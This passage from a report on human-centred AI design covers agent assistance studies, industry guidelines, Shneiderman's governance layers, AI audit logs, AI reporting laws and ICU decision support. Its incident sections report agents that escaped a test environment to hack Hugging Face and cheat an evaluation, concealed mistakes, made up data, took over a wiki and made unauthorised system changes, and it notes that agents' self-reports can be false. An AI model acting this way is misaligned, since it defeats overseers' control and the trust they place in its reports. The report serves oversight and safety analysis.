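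Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much occasional help improves an agent's results, using 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks alone and 51.9 per cent with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only a tenth of them. However, the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, and it supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of cases where the agent had none. Few people who delegate a task already know how to solve it so well, so help from real users may improve the results less.

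The 12 human participants gave the interface a respectable usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it often. The most common complaint was that it was slow.

### Microsoft's and Google's guidelines

Large companies have written their own rules for designing products with AI. Amershi, Weld and colleagues published Microsoft's 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). They collected 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research, grouped them into 35 concepts and discarded those that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI. They tried out the remaining 20 on real products and cut the list to 18. They then asked 49 design practitioners to check the guidelines against 20 popular products, such as music recommenders, voice assistants and navigation apps. This evaluation showed that the guidelines were relevant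 to many products, but not that following them makes a product better. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that Microsoft, unlike Google and Apple, had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

Microsoft's main addition to Shneiderman's rules is advice for systems that guess. Designers should make clear how often the system is likely to be wrong, make its suggestions easy to dismiss or correct, and have it do less when it is unsure what the user wants. An AI travel agent that cannot tell which of two airports its user means should ask her. Other guidelines cover changes over time, such as how a system learns from its users and tells them about new features.

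Microsoft's guidelines conflict with Shneiderman's rule about consistency. Amershi and colleagues point out that many AI components are inherently inconsistent because they respond to differences that users do not notice and change as they learn. The same words may produce a different suggestion after an update. Microsoft still recommends that systems learn from users' behaviour, but cautiously. One music service, for instance, updated its suggestions below the song a listener had chosen and left the list above unchanged. Designers can often reconcile the two positions by keeping the controls constant while the content changes.

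The Microsoft list has no rule about progress indicators or completion reports, probably because Amershi and colleagues left out general interface advice and because most of the products they tested responded within seconds. They also found few examples of telling users when to take control, so they merged that recommendation into the guideline about doing less when unsure. For an agent that works for an hour and may get stuck halfway, progress indicators, completion reports and prompts to take control should each have their own rule.

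The *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, starts earlier in the design process. It tells teams to check whether a problem needs AI at all, since a simple rule often works as well and is easier to explain and repair. If AI is suitable, the team then decides whether to automate the task or augment the person doing it. The guidebook suggests automating work that is boring, dangerous or beyond people's abilities, and augmenting people when they enjoy the task or feel responsible for it, when the stakes are high, or when their preferences are hard to put into words.

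Shneiderman objected that this "buys into the need to choose", though he noted that Google also describes automation and augmentation working together. The Lisbon trip shows why the choice is awkward. Google lists hotel booking among the tasks that suit an agent, but also says people want to stay in control when they share financial information or have a vision they cannot easily describe, and booking a hotel may involve both. The guidebook's criteria work better for single steps than for the whole errand. Designers can automate the search through hundreds of rooms and let the traveller choose among the last three.

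In practice, Google and Shneiderman differ less than his objection suggests. Even for automated tasks, Google says designers should almost always let people preview, test, edit or undo what the AI does. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces a more recent set of PAIR principles, which replaces the two-way choice with an "appropriate level of user autonomy". Designers should find out which tasks people are willing to delegate, how they can steer the AI and when to leave them in full control.

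Microsoft's 18 guidelines apply once a team has decided to build an AI feature, so they do not help it choose between automation and augmentation or recognise that it should build something else. They make the amount of automation depend partly on how certain the system is, which is useful when, for example, an automated travel agent is unsure what a user wants.

### How designers use the guidelines

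Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners, mainly designers and product managers, from 23 teams in 14 organisations for *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*. All the interviewees had used Google's guidebook, and problems with choosing what to build came up repeatedly. One interviewee described a data science team that had tried to predict when the last search result would finish loading. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results.

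Practitioners used the guidebook not only to design screens but also to teach themselves and their colleagues, to give designers and engineers a shared vocabulary, and to win arguments. One product manager explained that without shared principles, a discussion about a feature could come down to personal preference. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, often with examples from their field, because advice about a running app does not transfer easily to medical imaging.

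Their main criticism was that the guidebook helped them improve a design they already had, but not find a problem worth solving. Some had little say in which problem to solve. One designer said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", which left few chances to ask whether they needed it. Most teams also discovered problems during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive. Rules for feedback and undo can't make people want a product, so teams have to follow Shneiderman's advice to start with users before his interface rules can help.

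These interviews probably make guidelines look more useful than they are. The researchers recruited only people who already used the guidebook, and 16 of the 31 worked at Google. Google's PAIR team ran the study, and Google Research paid for it. Nobody from engineering or data science took part.

Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) did include engineers and data scientists in the interviews for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*. They found that AI and UX practitioners share information through "leaky abstractions", improvised representations that show colleagues in other fields the low-level details of a system. Designing the travel agent's approval step requires this kind of exchange. To decide when to interrupt the user, a designer needs an engineer to explain which actions the software can reverse, and the engineer needs the designer's research on which interruptions people will tolerate.

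Teams that follow guidelines still have to decide whether they have done enough. The practitioners Yildirim and colleagues interviewed often saw improvements in their products, but several struggled to measure what the guidelines had contributed. They looked at adoption, satisfaction and how many tasks people completed. One wanted to know how other teams decide what is "good enough" to launch.

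## Engineering practice, safety culture and outside oversight

Users cannot tell from an interface whether its makers tested the system properly or ignored earlier failures. In the 737 MAX, for example, a better cockpit display could not have made up for the information Boeing left out of the manual. Shneiderman therefore adds three layers of responsibility: the team that builds the system, the organisation that employs the team, and outside bodies that check both.

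By early 2021 there were more than 400 reports on responsible AI, but Shneiderman thinks ethical principles are too vague to guide engineers. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he accepts principles such as "mitigate social biases" but says engineers also need specific guidelines, clear examples and criteria for judging their work. Otherwise they cannot know which tests to run or what results are good enough to launch a system.

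Each layer corresponds to one of Shneiderman's three aims. Sound technical practice makes a system reliable, good management makes it safe, and independent oversight makes it trustworthy. He chose "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. A company needs outside evidence to show that it deserves the trust it can win through advertising.

### The 15 recommendations

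"Bridging the gap between ethics and practice", the October 2020 paper, turns the layers into 15 recommendations, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, lists in three groups:

| Layer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Team: reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
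| Organisation: safety culture | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training for safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
| Industry: trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance that compensates for AI failures; civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes |

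Shneiderman later gave government a layer of its own, which is why Xu describes four.

Shneiderman stresses that a model's performance depends on its training data, so development teams should collect and test separate data for each setting. A model trained on one hospital's records may fail in another that treats older patients. Bias testing means checking whether the data are current and fair, and then whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Explanations help the people affected by a system's decisions. Someone who learns why a bank refused her a mortgage can challenge the decision or change her application. In his BayCHI slides, Shneiderman also suggests interfaces that let applicants explore the decision beforehand, so that a refusal does not surprise them.

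Shneiderman's most useful advice for managers is to have staff report near misses and a review board discuss them at regular meetings, as hospital boards do. Suppose that software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse notices. Nobody is hurt or complains, but the same error may reach a patient on a busier night. Shneiderman's models for this include the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States and the Food and Drug Administration's system for reporting harmful events.

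Sceptics reply that deadlines and competition will soon weaken a company's commitment to these practices. Shneiderman answers that companies should publish annual safety reports with standard measures and accept independent oversight, which would let outsiders hold managers to that commitment.

Outside overseers also have weaknesses. Accounting firms could audit AI projects as they audit accounts. Shneiderman counts their close relationships with clients as an advantage because clients are then likely to follow their advice, but auditors may hesitate to upset the clients who pay them. Insurers have long promoted building codes and could similarly refuse to cover AI systems that fall below a set standard, but they need records of past failures to price the risk. Campaigners can act without anyone's permission. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, got large companies to reduce gender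 and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years.

Among government bodies, Shneiderman most admires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). He finds the idea of a National Algorithms Safety Board appealing but thinks it more realistic to strengthen the agencies that already oversee each industry. In his slides for a 2017 talk, *Algorithmic Accountability*, he sets out oversight at three points: review of plans, continuous monitoring, and analysis after a failure. He also asks whether the overseer has subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence.

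According to Research Features, a magazine that summarises academic work, Shneiderman recognises that a self-driving car can fail even if each of its parts passes its tests, so somebody has to review the whole system. He also recognises that the car's chips, data and online services come from many suppliers, who may change them daily. He doubts that any industry could adopt all 15 recommendations, and expects the changes to take decades. Each recommendation still needs testing. Most have a good record in aviation or medicine, which is a reason to try them on AI but not proof that they will work there.

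Cost is another obstacle for small teams. In VentureBeat's *As AI booms, reducing risks of algorithmic systems is a must*, Shneiderman says that safety effort has to rise with the risks. On that view, a music recommender needs far less safety work than software that doses patients.

### A flight recorder for AI

The most concrete recommendation is an audit trail modelled on the flight recorder. Shneiderman wants a recorder "in every robot". *The case for an ethical black box* had already proposed that robots continuously record sensor data and their internal state. The same researchers built and tested several versions on small robots before publishing a draft standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Stanford HAI's *Should Self-Driving Cars and Care Bots All Come with Black Box Recorders* describes proposals, with Gregory Falco as first author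 and Shneiderman as second, to extend the idea to any autonomous system.

An AI agent that works on a computer may have no sensors, so its recorder has to log other things. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A good log of that episode would contain the user's request, the agent's permissions, the model version, every command with its time and result, any approval the user gave, and the reasoning the agent wrote out as it worked. Shneiderman would add a history of who designed, coded, tested and revised the system.

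The company's engineers would first read the log to find the earliest command that went beyond the request, then ask why nothing stopped it. They might find that the user had asked only for a connection, that the agent went on to update the operating system, and that the software classed updates as harmless. The agent's written reasoning could help explain its choice, but investigators should check it against the commands, since an agent's description of its own work can be false.

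An internal review board would then decide whether the problem extended beyond one computer. If the harm was serious, outside investigators would need the same records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what a company should put in its incident report from what it should keep and hand over on request. This matters because a full log may contain the user's private files, which do not belong in a public report.

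The team could change the product in response to the finding by requiring users to approve system updates and adding the episode to the tests that every new version must pass. Later logs would show whether agents still attempted such updates and whether users were now approving them without reading.

In aviation, for example, investigators used recorder data to study crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. The findings led to a better terrain warning system, which the Flight Safety Foundation says has "all but solved" the problem. Crashes are now so rare that recorders are seldom needed to investigate them. Walker's *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* describes how the industry now monitors data from ordinary flights, which reveals problems before anyone is hurt.

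The comparison between aviation and AI is imperfect. An aircraft type stays much the same for years, so a lesson from one crash applies to the whole fleet. An AI product may have a new model by the time investigators finish, and they would have to rerun the episode on that model to learn whether the fault is still there. Aviation also has independent investigators with access to the flight recorder. A log that only the developer can read is useful for engineering but gives outsiders much less reason to trust the product.

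### OpenAI's published incidents

In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They found about 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The edit history served as a flight recorder that OpenAI did not control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

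OpenAI published six reports on 16 September about models that had tried to conceal mistakes, made up data or acted without permission during training or evaluation. It disclosed four more cases in mid-October. The company's new rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Because these categories describe behaviour rather than injuries, they include near misses, which is close to what Shneiderman asked for.

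A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of its October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company also decides which cases to publish. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that company officials had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set. That figure may include cases that OpenAI's disclosure rules do not cover, so outsiders cannot tell how much is missing from its disclosures. A list of cases also cannot show how common the behaviour is without the number of times the agents ran safely.

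OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it points to its detailed technical report and to an independent report that it commissioned and published. It also argues that every major AI company has found the same problem. If so, other companies' silence is weak evidence that their systems are safe, and a lawsuit that relies on one company's admissions may discourage others from making any. Aviation's reporting schemes face the same tension between learning from mistakes and punishing them.

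Published cases also tend to lack detail. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the independent evaluator METR collected 24 incidents from public sources, most of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. It found that many accounts contained too little information to grade or interpret easily.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, identifies a more specific gap. It examines OpenAI's account of agents that misbehaved on long tasks, using the methods engineers use to verify safety-critical systems. Such engineers would trace a failure to the requirement that the system broke, then ask why the tests missed it. OpenAI's public account does not do this. Two rules in the company's published specification for its models were relevant, but its published tests covered one only in an easy form and the other not at all. The account explains what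 went wrong and how OpenAI retrained the model, but not whether the missing tests now exist.

### Reporting and audit laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident when it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

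That threshold excludes most near misses, which have given aviation regulators their most useful warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat in an evaluation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

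Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the reports need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. This is enough to alert an official but too little to reconstruct a failure. The California Legislature also exempted the reports from the state's public records law. The public will instead get annual anonymised summaries, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says must begin by 1 January 2027.

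New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 has similar rules and adds the kind of external audit Shneiderman proposes. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

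According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for safety disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies, so an auditor who checked a company against its own undemanding framework could truthfully report that it had passed.

California has begun to address this by passing laws to register AI auditors, set minimum standards for them, and create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the government set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and widen incident reporting. The recommendations, which are not law, also include a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor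 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but now wants the law to also require monitoring of models during development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks such rules could hold back competitors with less money. OpenAI may be motivated by safety, competitive advantage or both, but the rule could improve safety in any case.

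An investigator in Shneiderman's scheme would need the logs, but even a legal power to demand records does not guarantee getting them. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the security of its models, and his lawsuit alleges that the company responded with blog posts, a little public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

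The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making Shneiderman's idea of human control a legal duty. Developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine, must design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

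The EU's rules for high-risk AI reach further into design than the American laws on reporting and audits, but they will take effect later. The EU had planned to apply the main rules from August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

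A developer could meet part of the duty by providing a clear display and a stop button. But a nurse looking after several patients also needs time to read the display, a reason to doubt it, and colleagues who will support her if she overrules it. Designers have to study the ward to find out whether she has these.

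## Studying intensive-care staff before designing decision support

Ergosign's designers studied intensive-care wards for a project called IMEDALytics, the first of three case studies in *Exercises in Human-Centered AI*. In this 2021 paper, Dieter Wallach and colleagues apply Shneiderman's argument to their own work. Wallach and Sven Fackert worked at the Kaiserslautern University of Applied Sciences, and their co-authors Lukas Flohr and Annika Kaltenhauser at Ergosign.

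The paper is a two-page summary of a talk. Wallach and colleagues argue that an AI system becomes human-centred through user research, collaborative design and evaluation, the ordinary methods of UX design. They expect these methods to improve people's experience of the system and so make them more likely to adopt it. They call ethnographic research, which involves observing people in their own surroundings, indispensable. Three projects by one group can illustrate that claim but not prove it, because nobody built the same systems without the research for comparison.

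### The problem of fluid replacement

IMEDALytics is a clinical decision-support system for fluid replacement. Such systems give clinicians assessments or suggestions about a patient. Kaltenhauser and Rheinstädter (2019) explain in *IMEDALytics* that intensive-care staff have to quickly replace the fluid a patient loses, so that enough blood circulates to carry oxygen to the organs. They must decide whether the patient needs an infusion, which solution to use and how much to give. Mistakes can leave a patient on a ventilator for a long time. Ergosign's partners were Philips, the intensive-care department of Aachen's university hospital, RWTH Aachen and Trier University.

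The planned system extracts recommendations from written medical guidelines, compares the patient's data with treatment patterns from large sets of patient records, and suggests a treatment. A person always makes the final decision, and doctors can enter feedback.

Fluid replacement is a promising subject for decision support because experienced doctors disagree about it. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues followed six intensive-care teams in an American hospital system on their morning rounds. They were studying sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Staff largely followed protocols when they first suspected sepsis, but doctors differed in how much fluid they gave. Software has more room to help with that decision than with steps where it would only repeat a well-known protocol. The disagreement also makes the software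 harder to evaluate, since often nobody can say which dose was right.

Wallach and colleagues derive four design questions from the project:

- How can a system combine clinicians' experience, flexibility and creativity with the strengths of AI?
- How can it offer diagnoses and treatments without reducing clinicians' self-efficacy?
- Which design processes lead to an interface that people still find good to use in the long term?
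- How does the way a system presents information affect how transparent it seems, and whether clinicians trust it?

### Three visits to intensive-care units

The designers visited intensive-care units at the university hospital in Aachen and at Dortmund Hospital three times. They used contextual inquiry, which combines observation with interviews. Observers can see routine actions that staff no longer notice and so don't mention, but they have to ask a nurse why she ignored an alarm.

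In the second part of *IMEDALytics*, Kaltenhauser and Rheinstädter (2021) found that doctors saw each patient at fairly long intervals and chose the treatment. Nurses saw patients more often, monitored their condition and checked whether the treatment was reaching its targets, and the doctors relied on their observations. Staff exchanged information at shift changes, during examinations and whenever somebody wanted a second opinion. One hospital recorded orders and medication digitally, while the other used standardised paper sheets. The units were noisy, partly because many devices sounded for minor events, and staff walked long distances between rooms and rarely had a break.

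During 27 months of fieldwork in the intensive-care unit of a large academic hospital, Becker and Hoyer (2024) observed the consequences of designing for one doctor reading a recommendation. In *The anatomy of clinical decision-making*, they contend that the unit's decision-support system was based on the assumption that individual doctors make the decisions, which did not match how the unit made them.

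Staff in Aachen and Dortmund said they wanted a decision-support system, and one doctor called it "a dream come true". This is weak evidence of need, because the researchers asking them had come to design one. The project was already committed to machine learning and decision support before the visits, which followed a workshop with the partners. The researchers could therefore influence what the system showed, to whom and when, but it was too late to ask whether quieter alarms or another nurse would help patients more. The project only partly followed Shneiderman's order, in which a team studies people before it chooses the technology.

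The two Ergosign articles do not give the number of staff observed or the hours spent with them. By comparison, *How do clinicians use electronic health records for respiratory support decisions?* reports nine observations with nine care teams, totalling 35 hours. Kaltenhauser, Rheinstädter and colleagues (2020) also published a research paper on designing decision support in intensive care, *You Have to Piece the Puzzle Together*.

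### From a user journey to requirements

The IMEDALytics designers condensed their notes from several days on a ward into personas and user journeys, because such notes are hard for a software team to use. A persona is an invented person who stands for a group of users. Ward doctors, nurses and doctors who do research have different needs, so the designers needed personas for all three groups.

A user journey sets out one person's work in order, usually with what the person does, knows and finds difficult at each step. For fluid replacement, it might begin when a nurse notices that a patient is producing little urine. She tells a doctor, who examines the patient and orders an infusion. The nurse sets it up, checks the blood pressure an hour later and reports the result, perhaps to a different doctor because the shift has changed. When the steps are side by side, a team can see where someone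 lacks information that a colleague has.

Each difficulty in the journey can then become a requirement that the team can test. The findings from Aachen and Dortmund suggest several:

| Finding | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Nurses see patients more often than doctors do | Nurses can add observations, and doctors see them beside the suggested treatment |
| Patients pass from one shift to the next | The new shift can see what the system suggested, what staff did and why |
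| One hospital records its data on paper | The system shows how old its data are and which are missing |
| Many devices sound for minor events | The system makes no sound for anything that can wait |
| Staff walk long distances between rooms | Staff can check a patient's status without returning to one computer |

Wallach and colleagues say that journeys shift the focus from solving problems with technology to designing "experience potentials", psychologist Marc Hassenzahl's term for opportunities for good experiences. In the fluid example, a technology-focused team might aim for the most accurate dose, while a team working from the journey would also want the nurse to know that the doctor had seen her observation.

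Doctors emphasised that they needed to follow the system's reasoning, but in some situations staff under stress needed the result as quickly as possible to avoid mistakes. The right amount of explanation therefore depends on the situation. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that earlier design research in intensive care had mostly covered general requirements rather than what staff need to know to use an AI suggestion well.

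### Advice and self-efficacy

Sivaraman and colleagues tried ways of helping doctors other than giving them a diagnosis to accept or overrule. They built seven interfaces from eight kinds of information, including risk scores, unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and recommended treatments. 25 doctors in specialist training then thought aloud as they worked through four complex sepsis cases, three with an AI interface and one without.

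The most promising result for self-efficacy came from an interface that pointed out unusual features. It flagged that one patient had a history of heart valve disease, normally a reason to give less fluid, but her latest scan, according to her notes, showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for more evidence themselves, concluded that the problem had resolved and decided she could tolerate more fluid.

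Other information influenced doctors more directly. For a patient with too much fluid in his body, every interface mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw this considered giving them, and nine of those twelve did. Of the six doctors who worked without AI, one considered them. Listing an option can therefore change a treatment, even if the software leaves the choice open. The study cannot show whether the change would have helped the patient, because the cases had no agreed right answer.

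Some of the doctors also wanted to form their own impression of a patient before they saw the AI's description, which would protect their sense of being in charge. But *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, cites one in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. A doctor who has already made up her mind can easily dismiss a second opinion. If that result holds in intensive care, designers may have to give up a little accuracy or a little self-efficacy.

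### One risk alert, shown in two ways

Suppose software predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The simplest alert shows only a score, such as "Risk within 12 hours: 70%." A nurse can read it in a second, but she cannot tell whether the patient is getting worse, or whether the score accounts for the fluid she gave ten minutes ago.

A fuller alert shows the same 70 per cent risk, but also shows that the risk was 45 per cent four hours ago and that the rise comes mainly from falling blood pressure and low urine output. It gives a plausible range of 50 to 85 per cent, which is wide because the last blood test is six hours old and few patients in the records also had heart failure.

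Each addition supports a different action. The trend helps staff judge how urgently to see the patient. Staff can check the reasons at the bedside, where they might find that a blocked catheter explains the low urine output. The range, with its explanation, shows the doctor that a new blood test would make the prediction more reliable. However, the reasons describe what raised the score, which may not be what is making the patient ill. If bleeding caused both the low urine output and the low blood pressure, it would be wrong to regard the urine output as a cause.

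Even a bare score can be useful. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, moderate scores prompted doctors to gather more information. One doctor read that a patient had an even chance of needing vasopressors, and decided to give her a small amount of fluid and see how she responded. Some reasons, on the other hand, do not help. The researchers saw no influence from a list of the features that a patient shared with similar patients, probably because doctors were looking for anomalies. A doctor who already knows that the blood pressure is falling may learn more from the note about heart failure.

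Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted more explanation for complex decisions than for simple ones. One nurse contrasted predicting when a patient will move to another bed with diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles another lung disease. Another said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. An alert could meet these different needs by showing the score and trend first and the rest on request. A test comparing this fuller alert with the bare score should include some false alarms, because the fuller alert could be worse if it makes them more convincing.

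### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

Reviews disagree about how much explanations help. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. Some of the difference may come from what the researchers compared. If doctors using AI with explanations do better than doctors without AI, the improvement may be due to the AI's accuracy rather than the explanations.

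The fairer comparison is between the same AI with and without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with predictions and explanations. The effect varied between dermatologists, as 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Average performance can also improve without clinicians catching more of the system's errors, because they may only be accepting more of its good advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made participants slightly better overall at deciding when to rely on AI, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the system presented its advice. The improvement came from following correct advice more often. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and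 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be chance.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from an experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from the language model GPT-4. Of these three, one saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

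Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to notice the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, not with the diagnosis alone. When the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 80.0 per cent of cases with the list, 30.4 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists also agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0 per cent) than when it was right (90.8 per cent), which suggests that few of them checked the steps closely.

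These comparisons rest on few cases, since the model with step-by-step reasoning got only four of the 20 wrong. It was also more accurate than the model that gave only a diagnosis, which got five wrong. When the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference, though this also removed the cases where it could have helped most. All three groups of radiologists rated the advice as similarly helpful, so a design team that relied on satisfaction ratings could have chosen the list, the format that misled radiologists most.

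Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

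The physicians had first answered alone, so the researchers could tell who changed their minds. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the system's correct answer 76.9 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0 per cent if they did not. Those who had been right resisted a wrong answer 92.0 per cent of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 34.8 per cent when they thought a source supported it. The last figure is based on only 23 decisions. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported an answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Trusting the sources was usually sensible, since the system was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated an answer saw support for it. The risk is that, in the remaining cases, checking the source makes a physician more confident in a mistake.

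Expertise may offer some protection against relying too much on AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations written by language models made lay people over-rely on AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But the paper notes that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

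The test closest to the work IMEDALytics was designed for took place in a simulated intensive-care unit in London. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians each treat six simulated sepsis patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

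Physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. They would also have stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones, so a system that kept doctors fully in charge would have lost some good advice. The explanations do not seem to have helped them find the dangerous doses. Among the 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could track, those who saw an unsafe recommendation looked more at the AI screen but no more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often. They may simply have recognised an extreme dose, which would not protect them against a subtler error. They also had no time pressure, unlike staff on a real ward.

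Colleagues made more difference. If requests for senior help count as catching the error, physicians caught 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, and senior doctors 28 per cent. But the nurse, following a script, persuaded two junior doctors to let an unsafe recommendation go ahead. The visits to Aachen and Dortmund had already shown that staff seek second opinions spontaneously. A decision-support system could make this easier by letting doctors send a senior colleague the patient's data and their own plan before the colleague sees the software's recommendation.

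## Designing for passengers in driverless buses

Ergosign's second project concerned public buses in which nobody on board makes driving decisions, whereas in intensive care a doctor always makes the final decision about treatment. Wallach and colleagues compare riding in one of these buses to sharing a taxi, because passengers book a ride and the bus has no timetable or fixed stops. It also has no driver or attendant, so passengers who are confused or frightened have nobody to ask.

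The designers wanted to know how a driverless bus should communicate with its passengers, and how to test an interface for the whole journey, including before and after the ride. *Chat or Tap?* (Flohr, Kalinke and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project's research included discussions with 76 citizens and two online surveys, of 456 and 148 people. The designers also held workshops with public transport operators, city councils and urban planners. The project had already settled on driverless vehicles, so this research could shape the service but not establish whether passengers would rather keep the driver.

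### What a bus driver does besides driving

A bus driver waits for someone running to the stop, explains why the bus isn't moving and, at the terminus, wakes a passenger who has fallen asleep. On a driverless bus, an interface or a person elsewhere has to take over these jobs. Some of the requirements below come from prototypes Flohr and colleagues built, and others follow from questions people raised while testing those prototypes.

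| Stage | What a driver does | What passengers need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Stops where people expect the bus | Directions to the pick-up point |
| Before | Waits for someone who is late | A notice of how long the bus will wait |
| Before | Checks tickets | A code to scan at the door, and staff to deal with anyone who boards without one |
| During | Announces stops and delays | A display of the route, the next stops and the traffic |
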